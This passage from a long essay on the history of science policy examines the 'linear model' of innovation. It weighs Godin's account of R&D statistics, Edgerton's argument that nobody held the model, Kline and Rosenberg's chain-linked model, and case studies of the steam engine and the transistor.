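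In *The Idea of Technological Innovation*, Godin goes further and says that practitioners, not scholars, began the study of innovation. This account fits Holland, who was promoting laboratories, better than the division into scholarly communities does.

### How statistics kept the model in use

Godin argues that the model survived because governments began to measure research and used the model's stages as their categories. A survey can't get consistent answers about research spending until someone has defined research. Godin (2007) says in *What is Science?* that measurement usually starts with naming a concept, then defining it and dividing it into parts.

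The National Research Council avoided defining research in its 1920 directory of about 300 industrial laboratories by letting each firm decide what counted. The Council admitted that firms often used the word for work that was "nothing else than development".

Godin (2006), in *Research and development*, found that officials only gradually made development a separate category. At first, questionnaires listed various activities for firms to include, without a common name for them. Officials later treated development as a type of research, alongside basic and applied research. Finally, they separated it from research, which produced the term "R&D".

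Godin and Lane, in *Research or Development?*, ask why officials kept adding research and development together after they had separate names for them. Officials said that firms could not separate the two in their accounts, an explanation Godin and Lane find unconvincing. They point out that the combined total made spending on research look larger, which helped people who wanted more public money for it.

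The National Science Foundation used the three headings in its surveys in the 1950s, and in 1962 the OECD made them an international standard in the first *Frascati Manual*. Other classifications were possible, and the Soviet Union also counted scientific information services and standardisation as science. But once many countries had adopted the three headings, changing them would have made it harder to compare figures across years and countries. In the manual's 2015 edition, the OECD described its definitions as essentially unchanged. *The culture of numbers* (Godin, 2010) quotes a 1994 remark by the OECD's science directorate that, if the organisation closed, the loss of its statistics would probably affect the outside world most.

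The table below uses the three headings. The national figures are rounded National Science Foundation figures for 2021, and Donovan gave the figures for government laboratories in 2026.

| Type of work | Share of all US research and development | Share in the US government's own laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 15% | under 10% |
| Applied research | 18% | 16% |
| Experimental development | 67% | 74% |

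The table's rows list the first three stages of the linear model in order, but the figures would be the same in any order. All the national figures are for 2021, and that year's basic research can't have led to much of that year's development. The table also doesn't show whether the engineers behind the 67 percent used anyone's basic research, recent or a century old.

The statistics' omissions probably matter more than the order of the rows. Under the OECD's rules, work counts as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic and reproducible. The rules exclude routine product changes, copying and reverse engineering. The OECD notes that small mechanical engineering firms usually have no research department and often do such work under the heading of "design and drawing". Godin says that surveys covered small and medium-sized firms badly because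 they looked for regular research. A bicycle maker who improves a frame by trial and error, with no budget or records, would not appear in the table. A minister who used the table to find out where new technology comes from would therefore overlook much of what workshops and users contribute.

### Whether three headings imply an order

People can sort spending under three headings without believing that one leads to the next. The OECD denies that its headings form a sequence, and someone who thinks all innovation starts with customers could fill in its surveys without contradicting themselves.

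The definitions are a little less neutral than the headings. The OECD defines applied research as a search either for uses of the findings of basic research or for new ways to reach a goal set in advance. Only the first requires earlier basic research. The OECD's definition of development mentions practical experience as well as research, so it also leaves room for innovations that the National Science Foundation's 1952 definition ruled out. If the definitions kept people believing in the linear model, this change should have weakened that belief.

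Godin would probably reply that he is describing a habit of thought, which need not follow logically from the headings. Officials who see the same three categories every year come to think in them. In his 2006 paper, Godin also argued that rival models are at a disadvantage because they lack established statistics. A minister who believes in the linear model can promise to raise the share of basic research from 15 to 20 percent, and anyone can check later whether it happened. A minister who prefers Kline and Rosenberg's model might want engineers to learn more from customers' complaints, but no standard table measures whether they do.

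Godin's account explains convincingly why the categories are hard to replace, but less convincingly why people believe in the sequence. Rowland and Holland promoted versions of the model before any government published regular figures on basic and applied research. University scientists also had a reason to repeat it, whether or not anyone collected such figures. Budget officials did not always believe these scientists. Harold Smith, the director of the US Bureau of the Budget, suggested that Bush's report should have been called *Science: The Endless Expenditure*.

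Development takes about two-thirds of the money, so it should have received the most attention if statistics alone had shaped opinion. Godin and Lane complain that policymakers have instead given priority to research, and that development doesn't even have subcategories of its own. They attribute this to university scholars forming a large and articulate interest group, while developers have nothing comparable. That may well be right, but it attributes to the scientists' lobby much of the influence that Godin had earlier attributed to statistics.

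Roll-Hansen (2017), a philosopher of science at the University of Oslo, observes that the distinction between basic and applied research has little authority left in academic studies of science but survives in standard research statistics, public debate and scientists' understanding of themselves. This fits Godin's explanation, but it would fit equally well if scientists kept the distinction alive and statisticians followed them.

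Comparing countries might help to settle whether statistics sustain the linear model. Godin and Lane say very few official surveys still collect figures on basic research, and Godin had earlier written a note on their disappearance in Canada. If statistics do sustain the model, Canadian politicians should have stopped arguing in its terms sooner than American ones. This would be a better test than the history of the manuals, which can show when the headings became standard but not what people would have believed without them.

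Edgerton's work also raises a doubt about the earlier steps in Godin's history. A list of stages, whether in Holland's essay or on a survey form, may show only how someone sorted activities, not that anyone thought innovation worked that way.

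## Edgerton's claim that nobody held the model

Edgerton argued in a 2004 essay, "'The linear model' did not exist", that historians who look for the origins of the linear model are looking for something that never existed. Grandin, Wormbs and Widmalm published the essay in *The science-industry Nexus* (2004) with other papers from a Nobel Symposium that took the linear model as its starting point, so Edgerton was in effect rejecting the symposium's premise.

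Edgerton's argument has four premises. The people who describe the linear model are nearly always academics who reject it. Clear statements by believers are rare, and Bush's report, the usual source, neither sets out the sequence nor calls it a model. The economists who studied invention after the war did not develop the model. And governments and firms put most of their money into development, which seems odd if they thought new products came from basic research. Edgerton concludes that academic commentators invented the model as something to argue against.

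The premise about critics is easy to support. In the passage reprinted on Cafe Hayek, Rosenberg calls the model "economically naive and simplistic in the extreme", and flattering to scientists, but names nobody who held it. In CSPO's *Science*, an essay from a science policy centre at Arizona State University, a former student of Don Kash recalls his 1997 seminar at George Mason University. Kash left Bush's report off a long reading list because he wanted his students to learn about the linear model by studying its limitations. Students taught this way would know the model mainly from its critics.

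But this doesn't show that nobody ever believed the linear model. Everyone who writes about phlogiston today rejects it too, but eighteenth-century chemists used it to explain burning. Edgerton's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the other three premises.

Edgerton also doesn't think the model is harmless. *Crucial but humble advances are ignored by academic research* describes the paradox that the linear model is "embedded in our histories", yet "no academic would be seen dead" advocating it. In his view, scholars reject the model when they discuss it but follow it when they choose which inventions to write about. So his claim that the model did not exist means that nobody held it as a theory, which leaves room for people to have absorbed it as a habit.

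### Where inventions come from

Edgerton argues more broadly in *The Shock of the Old* that the usual histories of invention greatly exaggerate the role of academic science. They focus on organic chemistry and electricity in the nineteenth century, nuclear physics in the early twentieth, and molecular biology since the 1950s, linking each field to a famous technology. Yet only a tiny proportion of twentieth-century academic research was in particle physics or molecular biology. Chemistry was the largest academic science for most of the century, but these histories pay little attention to it or to academic medicine and engineering.

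He adds that academic research is a small part of all research, and that most scientists do no research. Bayer, the German chemical firm, set up a research laboratory in 1891, but in the early twentieth century only 20 percent of its chemists worked in research.

Historians who start from the atomic bomb and work backwards will find professors. That doesn't tell them how often new technology comes from professors, because they chose the bomb partly for its connection with physics. Edgerton's own list looks very different:

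- John Garand, who invented the standard American infantry rifle of the Second World War, worked at a government armoury.
- Ford's Model T came from a small firm and not from a laboratory.
- The largest corporate research project in early twentieth-century America may have been the American Tobacco Company's work on a cigar-making machine.
- In 1997 the two companies that spent the most on research and development anywhere were General Motors, with about £5.0 billion, and Ford, with about £3.8 billion. Intel spent £1.4 billion.

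He also retells a Soviet joke about an inventor who offers a ministry a new machine for making buttonholes. The minister has no use for it, because this is the age of the Sputnik.

From such cases Edgerton concludes that the great bulk of invention happens outside university laboratories, in the workshops and design centres of firms and armed forces. He says no serious analyst ever believed otherwise. He is probably right about where invention happens, but he does not count inventions to prove it. He distrusts patents, the obvious thing to count, because many improvements are unpatentable and most patents are worthless.

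He also argues that universities tended to follow practice. Besides flight and photography, his examples are metallurgy, which came after a great deal of specialised metal manufacture, and solid-state physics, which came after solid-state devices. Industrial firms began the scientific study of photography, metals and semiconductors, and universities took it up later. This is good evidence against the sequence claim but weaker evidence against the dependence claim, because a science that arrives late can still make later technology possible. People made metal goods for thousands of years without metallurgy, but that doesn't show they could have made the alloys in a jet engine without it.

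Edgerton also cites universities' low income from patent licences as a reason to doubt that they drive new industries. At the start of this century, American universities and hospitals earned about $1 billion a year from licences and spent $30–40 billion a year on research, or roughly three cents earned for every dollar spent. But Arrow's argument about information implies that even very useful research will bring in little licence income, since anyone can use a published result without paying. The figures show that universities capture little of the value of their work, but they don't show how large that value is.

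An invention made outside a university may still depend on basic research. Edgerton's list of Nobel prizes for work in industry includes those of Clinton Davisson and Arno Penzias, both of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Davisson showed that electrons behave like waves, and Penzias helped discover the radiation left over from the Big Bang. If firms do basic research too, showing that most inventions come from firms mainly weakens the case for giving research money to universities, and does much less to show that technology can do without basic research.

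### X-rays, the bomb, the magnetron and the laser

Edgerton accepts that academic research has sometimes led to new technology. He calls X-rays and atomic weapons good examples, and the cavity magnetron and the laser poor ones.

X-rays are the easiest case. Wilhelm Röntgen, a university physicist, found them in 1895 while studying electrical discharges, and doctors were using them within months.

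Atomic weapons also began with academic physics, since scientists discovered nuclear fission before anyone set out to build a bomb. But Edgerton thinks the usual story gives the physicists too much credit for what happened next. Most of the wartime project's $2 billion went on building two factories, at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Research and development cost $70 million, or 3.5 percent, though writers often quote the full $2 billion as the cost of the research. Edgerton assumes the $70 million was split equally between the two types of bomb, which would mean each cost about ten times as much to develop as the DC4, an airliner of the 1930s, and about as much in real terms as a new car model does today. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, had previously supervised munitions contracts worth much more than the entire project.

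These figures show that research was a small part of the bomb's cost, but the bomb still depended on it, because without the discovery of fission the factories would have had nothing to make.

The cavity magnetron generates the powerful, high-frequency radio waves that wartime radar needed. Edgerton rejects it as an example of the linear model because people used it before academics studied it. This seems a little harsh, because although engineers had earlier magnetrons, John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at Birmingham University, built the high-power version that transformed Allied radar in 1940. Still, they were working for the navy and trying to make a device, so the magnetron is a poor example of curiosity leading to a product.

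Edgerton objects to the laser as an example because the US military guided and stimulated the academic research behind it. That counts against the funding claim, that scientists should choose their own topics, but not against the dependence claim, because a laser works by stimulated emission, a process Albert Einstein described in 1917 with no device in mind.

### What the spending shows

Edgerton calls "research and development" an unfortunate phrase, because development costs so much more than research that "development and research" would be more accurate. In 2021 development made up 67 percent of American spending on research and development, and basic research made up 15 percent. In its early years the National Science Foundation got less than 1 percent of federal research and development spending, though other agencies, including the military ones, also paid for basic research.

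But it's hard to infer beliefs from these shares. For every dollar that went to basic research in 2021, $1.20 went to applied research and about $4.50 to development. Someone who held the strictest form of the linear model, and thought that applying and developing a typical discovery costs this much more than making it, would want the country to spend in these proportions.

The shares can also change without anyone changing their mind. According to Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, a report to President Trump, industry's share of American research funding has roughly doubled since the 1950s, and industry has historically spent most of its money on late-stage product development. Imagine that the government always puts 30 percent of its research money into basic research, and that firms always put in 5 percent. When firms provide 40 percent of all the money, the share of basic research is

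0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 percent.

When firms provide 80 percent, it is

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 percent.

The national share of basic research has halved, although the government and the firms have all kept to the same policy. (In reality firms have not kept to theirs. Kratsios reports that their spending on basic research has grown rapidly over the past two decades and now rivals the federal government's.)

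Wartime spending is not a much better test. Bush's wartime science office paid mostly for applied research, but that is consistent with his view of basic research as capital, which can be drawn on in an emergency.

Policy since the 1970s fits Edgerton's view better. CSPO's essay lists a series of American measures that only make sense if discoveries don't turn into products unaided. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 strengthened universities' incentives to patent and license their discoveries. Sematech, a semiconductor consortium, began in 1987 as a response to Japanese firms that were winning customers with better manufacturing. The United States had invented the transistor and the integrated circuit but was losing the market for them. However, the essay treats these measures as corrections to a postwar system that did resemble the linear model, so they can't show that nobody acted on the model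 in the 1950s.

Edgerton's chapter contains some evidence that at least one firm did. It gives the share of turnover that DuPont spent on research and development:

| Period | Share of turnover |
|---|---|
| Before the First World War | about 1% |
| Between the wars | 3% |
| 1950s to 1970s | 7% |
| 1975 | 4.7% |
| 1980 | 3.6% |

DuPont's basic research had led to nylon, so its managers had reason to expect more new products from further research. At the end of the 1960s the company declared that its programme of developing new products from its own research had been an expensive failure. It then cut spending and emphasised short-range work on existing products. This looks very much like a firm that acted on a version of the linear model and gave it up when it didn't pay. But DuPont may only have had confidence in its own chemists, without any view about technology in general.

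A government can also spend as if it believed in the linear model while saying that it doesn't. Kratsios writes that the model "no longer holds", but the budget instructions annexed to his report tell agencies to focus on "foundational research" and to give special justification for expanding later-stage development. Zachary Pirtle, an engineer and former civil servant, points out this tension in Engineering Outcomes' *A better mythology for science?*. The two positions may be compatible, because Arrow's argument gives any government a reason to pay for early research that firms neglect and to leave the later stages to them.

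So Edgerton is right about where the money went, but spending totals are weak evidence of what anyone believed. Records of why people chose to spend the money, such as DuPont's verdict on its own programme, are better evidence.

### Statements by believers

Edgerton's premise about who stated the model is strongest for Bush, who never described basic research, applied research and development as successive steps. Kratsios nevertheless writes that Bush "presented a progression" through these stages. Edgerton had complained about this kind of attribution more than twenty years earlier.

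In Engineering Outcomes, Pirtle reports that Edgerton does agree that Bush implicitly used a different model, the "reservoir model", which Edgerton discusses in connection with the Dutch scholar Arie Rip. In this model, basic research fills a reservoir of knowledge, and people with practical problems can draw from it at any time and in any order. The knowledge they use may be a century old.

The reservoir model is therefore a version of the dependence claim without the sequence claim. This makes Edgerton's essay less radical than its title. He denies that Bush believed in a fixed order of events but grants that Bush gave basic science priority, and of the two, Bush needed only the priority for his argument. The distinction also explains how people can reject the linear model and keep most of what Bush said. Kratsios's report calls science "the pool of knowledge that underlies our technological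 pursuit", and Pirtle notes that this is almost the same metaphor as the reservoir.

Other people did state the sequence. The National Science Foundation did so in its 1952 report, Maclaurin's subcommittee set out a chain of stages for Bush, and Holland published a seven-step version in 1928. These statements refute the literal claim that the linear model did not exist.

Some apparent statements of the model are less clear. In 1934 Willis Whitney, who had founded General Electric's research laboratory, said that "discovery first and utilization after" was "the oldest thing in man's history". Godin uses this as the epigraph to his paper on Holland. A principle as old as mankind can't be about modern basic research, even if it sounds like the sequence claim. It also covers someone who finds by accident that a certain clay hardens in a fire and then makes pots from it. And according to Edgerton,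 General Electric set up Whitney's laboratory partly because it saw a commercial threat in a new kind of lamp invented by a German academic chemist, Walther Nernst.

Most of the people who stated the sequence clearly were trying to raise money or promote research laboratories. That doesn't show they were insincere, and they presumably expected Congress or company executives to find the claim plausible. Backhouse and Maas add that policymakers and economists before the Bush report generally thought industrial innovation relied on the discoveries of university scientists. Compton, one of Bush's allies, evidently thought in terms of a chain from scientific discovery to new products, though he thought it needed study and wanted MIT's economists to help explain it.

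Pirtle believes that many engineers still hold the linear model without stating it. He calls Edgerton "technically correct but practically irrelevant", given what people in government take for granted. One of his reasons is that American engineering students spend most of their first two years on mathematics and science before applied courses. This is weak evidence, because the easiest order for learning a subject can differ from the order in which it developed. Medical students learn anatomy before surgery, for example, but that doesn't show that anatomy developed first.

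Pirtle's better argument is about how managers treat tests. Managers who see engineering as the application of known science will expect every test to succeed and treat a failure as a sign of bad work, while those who expect to learn from building things will plan for several tests and some failures. If many managers hold the first view, the model has practical effects even though historians can't find it in a textbook. Pirtle gives no figures on how many do.

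### What the economists thought

The premise about economists is fairly well supported. Ballandonne (2018), in *The Old Economics of Science and the Nonlinear Model of Innovation*, argues against the accepted view that economists of science in the 1950s and 1960s developed or supported the linear model. The article concentrates on Richard Nelson and defines the model as a one-way relationship between science and technology in which the two don't advance at the same time.

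Nelson's 1959 survey of the economics of invention supports this reading, because it gives both demand and science a part in invention and doesn't require either to come first. Nelson probably got a reputation for holding the linear model because he argued that firms would pay for too little basic research, and people who believed in the model also wanted more money for basic research.

Maclaurin is the main counterexample. Godin credits him with proposing "what later came to be known as the linear model". Maclaurin's 1953 article is an uncertain basis for this, because it lists things that a society must be ready to do, and a society could be very ready to accept innovations while doing little science of its own. The sequence that his subcommittee wrote for Bush is much clearer. So at least one economist put his name to the sequence, though in the 1940s, before the period that Ballandonne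 covers.

In Issues in Science and Technology's *What Drives Innovation?*, a commentator from within the field says that innovation researchers once widely believed the linear model, then almost completely abandoned it over a quarter of a century. The passage names no believers, so it can't settle whether anyone held the model. But the commentator thinks that researchers went too far, and that the model is "not a bad first approximation" in a few fields, particularly biomedicine. Someone who partly defends the model has little reason to invent foolish believers in it.

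So the charge of attacking a straw man is fair against critics who attribute the full sequence to Bush, or to Nelson and his fellow economists, since none of them stated it. It is unfair against critics of the National Science Foundation's 1952 report, which stated the sequence almost word for word.

### Where Edgerton and Godin disagree

Pirtle notes in Engineering Outcomes that Godin felt he and Edgerton agreed about the linear model, and that Edgerton was focusing on the word "model". They do agree on a good deal, since both deny that Bush was the model's author and Godin accepts that the name came later than the texts.

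Godin credits the model to scientists, industrialists and economists who were trying to understand or promote research, while Edgerton credits it to the academics who later attacked it. For the lists of stages, the dates support Godin's account, because Holland published his list in 1928 and Rosenberg's obituary for the model appeared in 1991. But Holland and the National Science Foundation wrote for different purposes, and the idea that their texts express a single theory shared by a whole generation probably owes a lot to the critics who grouped them together.

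They also differ over what official categories prove. Edgerton could accept the history that Godin and Schauz give of the word "research". His complaint about the phrase "research and development" even assumes that a category can mislead people about where the money goes. But he could not accept the three statistical headings as evidence that anyone believed in the sequence. His argument is stronger here, because the headings don't imply an order.

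A division of labour between academics can work in the same way. In September 1944 Maclaurin wrote to Guerlac, the historian who was about to work with him on the Bowman committee, and suggested that economists and historians of science study modern science and engineering together. But Guerlac went back to Cornell, and the MIT economists worked on innovation and growth without historians. Backhouse and Maas blame the linear model, which in their view treated scientific progress and economic progress as separate. If they are right, the model affected people who never asserted it. But academic disciplines often drift apart, and Guerlac's choice of job may explain part of this case.

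Private records could help decide between Edgerton and Godin. Public statements about the linear model mostly come from people who wanted something, and spending figures fit almost any belief. Letters and minutes from officials setting budgets would be much better evidence, because the officials had no audience to persuade. If they reasoned from the model in these records, Godin would be right that it guided policy. If they argued about particular weapons, diseases and industries, and mentioned the model only when they wrote for Congress, Edgerton's view would look much stronger.

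## Rosenberg, Kline and Stokes on why the model does not fit

Nathan Rosenberg treated the linear model as a description of how technology develops, and he argued from the history of machines and industries that it is a bad one. He rejected the sequence claim but accepted a long-run form of the dependence claim. In a 1993 paper quoted in Cafe Hayek's *bonus quotation of the day 480* (2020), he saw "no reason to doubt" that in the long run a country like the United States needs scientific research for its economic success. But he complained that people who believe this often don't notice how many new technologies emerge without any recent science.

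### Rosenberg's arguments

Klein (2015), in *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology*, quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr's summary of Rosenberg's work. According to this summary, technology is "a field of knowledge by itself", with its own incentives and culture, rather than just science applied to production, and scientists get many of their problems and instruments from it.

Engineers know many things that scientists did not discover. Kline and Rosenberg cite three studies of aircraft by Walter Vincenti, an engineer who turned to history. They cover propeller tests, flush riveting (in which the heads of the rivets lie level with the aircraft's skin), and a method of calculation that engineers use and physicists mostly don't. Engineers built up this knowledge by testing and making things, and scientists would not usually have done the work.

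In *Exploring the Black Box* (1994), Rosenberg argues that we can understand what technologists know at any time only by studying the history that produced it. Electric power is a good example. Generating a kilowatt-hour took seven pounds of coal in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. This improvement came from many changes rather than a single breakthrough, as engineers kept raising the temperature and pressure of the steam and improved the alloys, boilers and turbines. Science also played a part, because physicists had long since explained why hotter steam can yield more work.

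Rosenberg's point about problems is easier to establish. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, describes how Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of General Electric's electronic components. No scientist had seen such surfaces before, because they existed only in the company's products. Langmuir's work on them won him a Nobel Prize and led to patents that protected the company's market for years.

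Instruments are the clearest case of science depending on technology. Pasteur needed the microscope and Galileo the telescope. The atmosphere blocks X-rays and gamma rays from space, so astronomers could not observe them properly until there were rockets and satellites. Brooks (1994), in *The relationship between science and technology*, thinks that nobody would have built them for science alone. Instruments developed for science are also used outside it. Physicists developed superconducting magnets to study particles, and hospitals now use such magnets in MRI scanners. The linear model leaves out this benefit of basic research, since the hospitals needed the physicists' equipment and not their findings about particles.

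None of this counts against the dependence claim, because two things can depend on each other. Kline and Rosenberg call it "moot" which has depended more on the other.

### Steam engines and thermodynamics

The steam engine is the standard counterexample to the linear model. Thomas Newcomen built his engine around 1710 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder and a spray of cold water condensed it, leaving a vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down, which pulled up the pump rod at the other end of a beam. John Smeaton later improved the engine by changing one feature at a time, raising the share of the fuel's energy that it turned into work from about 0.5 to 1 percent.

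James Watt repaired a model of Newcomen's engine in 1763 and started serious work on a better one around 1765. The cylinder had to be cold to condense the steam, but much of the next load of steam was then wasted reheating it. Watt solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. According to *Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, his first engine was four times as efficient as the type it replaced.

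Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published the general theory much later, in 1824, when steam engines already worked mines, drove ships and spun cotton. He says in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that the theory of these engines was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance". He calls Newcomen, Smeaton, Watt and other English engineers the engine's real creators.

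Carnot saw that an engine needs something cold as well as something hot, because it produces work only when heat passes from one to the other. He then imagined a perfect engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry the heat back to the furnace. If another engine could get more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures, part of that work could run the perfect engine backwards and return all the heat to the furnace, with some work left over. Repeating this would give endless work without using up any heat, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can get more work from the same heat than the perfect one, and the maximum depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol.

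Carnot wrongly thought that an engine uses up none of the heat that passes through it. Rudolf Clausius corrected this in 1850 and kept Carnot's main principle. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025), a paper on the physics, shows how Clausius used that principle to define entropy, the quantity he used to state the second law of thermodynamics.

In modern form, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

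1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvins), this is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 percent. Smeaton got about 1 percent and could not have known how much room for improvement was left.

The dates clearly refute the sequence claim if the science in question is thermodynamics. Historians disagree about what the engineers owed to other science.

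#### Watt's debt to Joseph Black

Joseph Black, a professor at Glasgow, discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs when it boils and steam releases when it condenses, with no change in temperature. John Robison, a friend of Black and James Watt, wrote that Watt owed his improved steam engine to Black's teaching, and Black believed something similar.

In a letter of 1814, Watt denied that Black's theory of latent heat had led to his improvements to the steam engine. In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, he recalls being puzzled that so little steam could heat so much cold water, and asking Black, who explained latent heat. Watt says the theory was useful for working out how much cold water an engine needed, but "did not lead to the improvements". He says they came from two simpler facts, that cold objects condense steam and that water in a vacuum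 boils below 100°F. The cylinder therefore had to cool below that temperature at every stroke, or the water in it would boil and spoil the vacuum.

Watt was defending his own reputation almost fifty years after the event. But as he points out, Black had called him "the sole inventor" of the improvement in written testimony for a patent trial in 1796–97. Watt is probably right about latent heat. He still concedes a debt to science in the letter, because he credits the fact about boiling in a vacuum to experiments by "Dr Cullen, and others", and calls it a recent discovery.

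Samuel Smiles, the Victorian biographer whose account appears on Grace's Guide, thought that conversations with Black had probably prompted Watt's first experiments. Smiles was guessing, but he could be right even if latent heat did not suggest the separate condenser. Watt also did much research without Black. The letter lists his measurements of the heat capacity of various metals, the volume of steam compared with water, and the amount of steam a small engine used at each stroke. The steam engine is therefore a poor example of tinkering without science. Watt did careful experiments, but he chose them because of a problem with a machine.

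#### The science of the vacuum

The historian of science H. Floris Cohen (2009) raises a more serious challenge in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, where he argues that Newcomen's engine depended on seventeenth-century physics. Galileo had learned from craftsmen that a suction pump cannot raise water more than about ten metres. His followers repeated the experiment with mercury and concluded that the space above the mercury was empty and that the weight of the atmosphere held the mercury up. Christiaan Huygens then sketched an engine that would create a vacuum with gunpowder. His assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with steam, and Newcomen turned the idea into a working machine.

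Cohen thinks no craft tradition would have led to this engine, because the ideas that empty space exists and that air presses on everything go against common sense. He makes a good case that the engine used a principle physicists had recently discovered. It is less clear how much of the physics Newcomen knew, since a craftsman could have seen or heard of a device without learning the theory behind it. Klein mentions a book in which Margaret Jacob uses archives to argue that English engineers of the period knew recent science well.

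Cohen concedes a lot to the other side. He surveyed about a dozen crafts that seventeenth-century scientists tried to improve with mathematics, from tuning organs to finding longitude at sea, and found that the craftsmen had gained almost nothing by 1700. Real conditions were too messy for the scientists' calculations, and few craftsmen could follow them.

If Cohen is right, the history starts with a problem in pumping water, which led to the physics of the vacuum. That physics made the engine possible, and Carnot later set out to explain the engine. This fits Rosenberg's view that science and technology influence each other. It fits neither the linear model nor the popular story in which ignorant mechanics were ahead of the scientists. Steam may also be an unusually favourable case for critics of the linear model. Brooks says that mechanical inventions often need little science, whereas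 electrical, chemical and nuclear technology depend on it heavily.

### The chain-linked model

Kline and Rosenberg thought people would keep using the linear model until they had something better. Their replacement, the *chain-linked model*, has five paths.

The *central chain* starts with a possible market. An engineer proposes a design to meet the need, then works it out in detail and tests it. The firm revises the design, puts it into production and sells the product. The first design may be an invention, but Kline and Rosenberg think it is more often an "analytic design", which rearranges existing components or adapts a known design to a new task. Either way, innovation starts with a design rather than research.

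*Feedback* runs backwards along the chain. Engineers redesign a product when it fails a test, and customers' complaints affect the next version. This continues long after a product first reaches the market. Kline and Rosenberg cite a study by John Enos of four new processes for refining oil. Introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year, and later improvements cut costs by considerably more.

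*Links to knowledge and research* run alongside the whole chain. An engineer with a problem turns first to what people already know. Kline and Rosenberg give the example of a carburettor that must mix fuel and air much more thoroughly than usual. The engineer asks, "Do I know of a device that does this?" If not, the engineer asks colleagues, then reads the literature, then consults experts. Only if none of these sources has an answer should the firm pay for research, which is slow and expensive and may not solve the problem.

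The research a firm needs also changes from one stage to the next. At the design stage it may look just like academic science. During development, engineers are more likely to study how the parts of a system behave together, and during production they study how to make the parts more cheaply.

A *direct link from research to design* covers the cases that the linear model describes best, in which a discovery makes a new kind of product possible. Kline and Rosenberg's examples are semiconductors, lasers, atom bombs and genetic engineering. They think such discoveries are rare, but important because they can create whole industries.

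Finally, *support flows back to science*. Scientists use products such as microscopes and computers, and firms fund research in the sciences behind their products, partly so that their staff can follow the work of scientists elsewhere.

Kline and Rosenberg come close to Bush in linking innovation to existing knowledge. They call it "ludicrous" to think that anyone could do important innovation with only the last two years' science, and they say that hardly any modern system could be designed without mechanics, electromagnetism or thermodynamics. This stock of knowledge is much like the reservoir that Edgerton finds in Bush. They disagree with Bush about what starts an innovation and how often it needs anything new from the reservoir.

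Kline and Rosenberg also explain why science helps some engineers much more than others. When engineers can use a science to predict results, as they often can with mechanics, they can calculate a good design before building anything. Otherwise they have to build and test one version after another, learning from each. Kline and Rosenberg call this "guided empiricism". In 1986 firms still relied on this slow and costly method to develop new alloys, drugs and the combustion chambers of jet engines. In Mokyr's terms, these techniques had a narrow epistemic base, meaning that people knew little about why they worked.

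Such projects are hard to plan. Kline and Rosenberg compare them to climbing a mountain with "false summits", because solving one problem often reveals another. A manager who fixes every detail at the start may commit money and people to a design that turns out to be hopeless. Under the linear model this should not happen, because research settles what will work before development begins.

Research is also a small part of the effort that goes into a new product. Brooks reports a 1967 estimate in which conceiving the product, including any research, takes 5–10 percent of the effort, and preparing to manufacture it takes 40–60 percent. He warns that the estimate leaves out projects that firms abandon early, so research takes a larger share of all innovative work than these figures suggest.

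### The transistor in both models

The transistor is a fairer test than the steam engine, because it is one of the linear model's best examples.

By 1931, physicists had used quantum theory to explain why some solids conduct electricity, some don't, and semiconductors fall in between. During the Second World War, radar needed a detector for very high-frequency waves, which ordinary vacuum tubes handled badly. Engineers used crystal rectifiers, small pieces of silicon or germanium that let current through in only one direction. To make good ones, laboratories learned to purify these materials and control the impurities in them.

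AT&T needed amplifiers to boost signals on long telephone lines, and the vacuum tubes it used were bulky and unreliable. According to Brooks, Bell Labs set up a group to study semiconductors, hoping to replace the tubes. In 1945 one of its physicists, William Shockley, designed a semiconductor amplifier that should have worked in theory but didn't. John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material inside. While studying these surfaces, Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first working transistor in December 1947, with two metal contacts pressed against a piece of germanium. Shockley then worked out the theory of a sturdier design, the junction transistor, which Bell Labs had working by 1951.

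Much of the science came after the transistor. Brooks says the device revived research on metals and crystal growth and gave rise to a new science of tiny imperfections in nearly perfect crystals. Materials science began partly as an attempt to understand how to improve semiconductor devices.

| Step | Linear model | Chain-linked model |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists explain semiconductors | Basic research | Stored knowledge |
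| Wartime laboratories purify silicon and germanium | Applied research, but for a different product | Support flowing back to science |
| Bell Labs looks for a replacement for vacuum tubes | No place | Need at the start of the central chain |
| A failed amplifier leads to a theory of surfaces | No place | Feedback from a test, then new research |
| Research on surfaces leads to the first transistor | Research leads to application | Direct link from research to design |
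| Bell Labs develops the junction transistor | Development | Redesign in the central chain |
| Scientists study crystals to improve transistors | No place | Links from production to research |

The linear model describes the long run well. Physicists understood the basics of semiconductors before anyone built a transistor, and Works in Progress is right that Bell Labs would not have set up its group without that knowledge. The model describes the years inside Bell Labs much less well, because researchers there went back and forth between theory and devices. For example, Shockley's failed amplifier led to the research that produced the transistor.

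The case supports the dependence claim, but only part of the funding claim. The physicists of around 1930 were not trying to help telephone companies, but Bell Labs chose semiconductors because it wanted an amplifier. Brooks says that in research of this kind, managers choose the field and leave the daily decisions to the scientists.

Brooks also mentions training, a contribution that is missing from both columns. In 1964 the US National Research Council surveyed about 1,900 scientists with doctorates who worked in industry on solid-state physics and electronics. Only 2.5 percent had done their doctorates in solid-state physics, while 73 percent had trained in other branches of physics, most often nuclear physics. Nuclear research had helped the electronics industry by training people, even though few of its results were useful there. This is a reason to fund a wide range of science, whether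 or not anyone applies the discoveries.

### Stokes's two questions

Stokes thought that people had turned two ideas in Bush's report into two straight lines. One runs from basic to applied research, so that the closer a project is to one end, the further it is from the other. The other line is the linear model itself.

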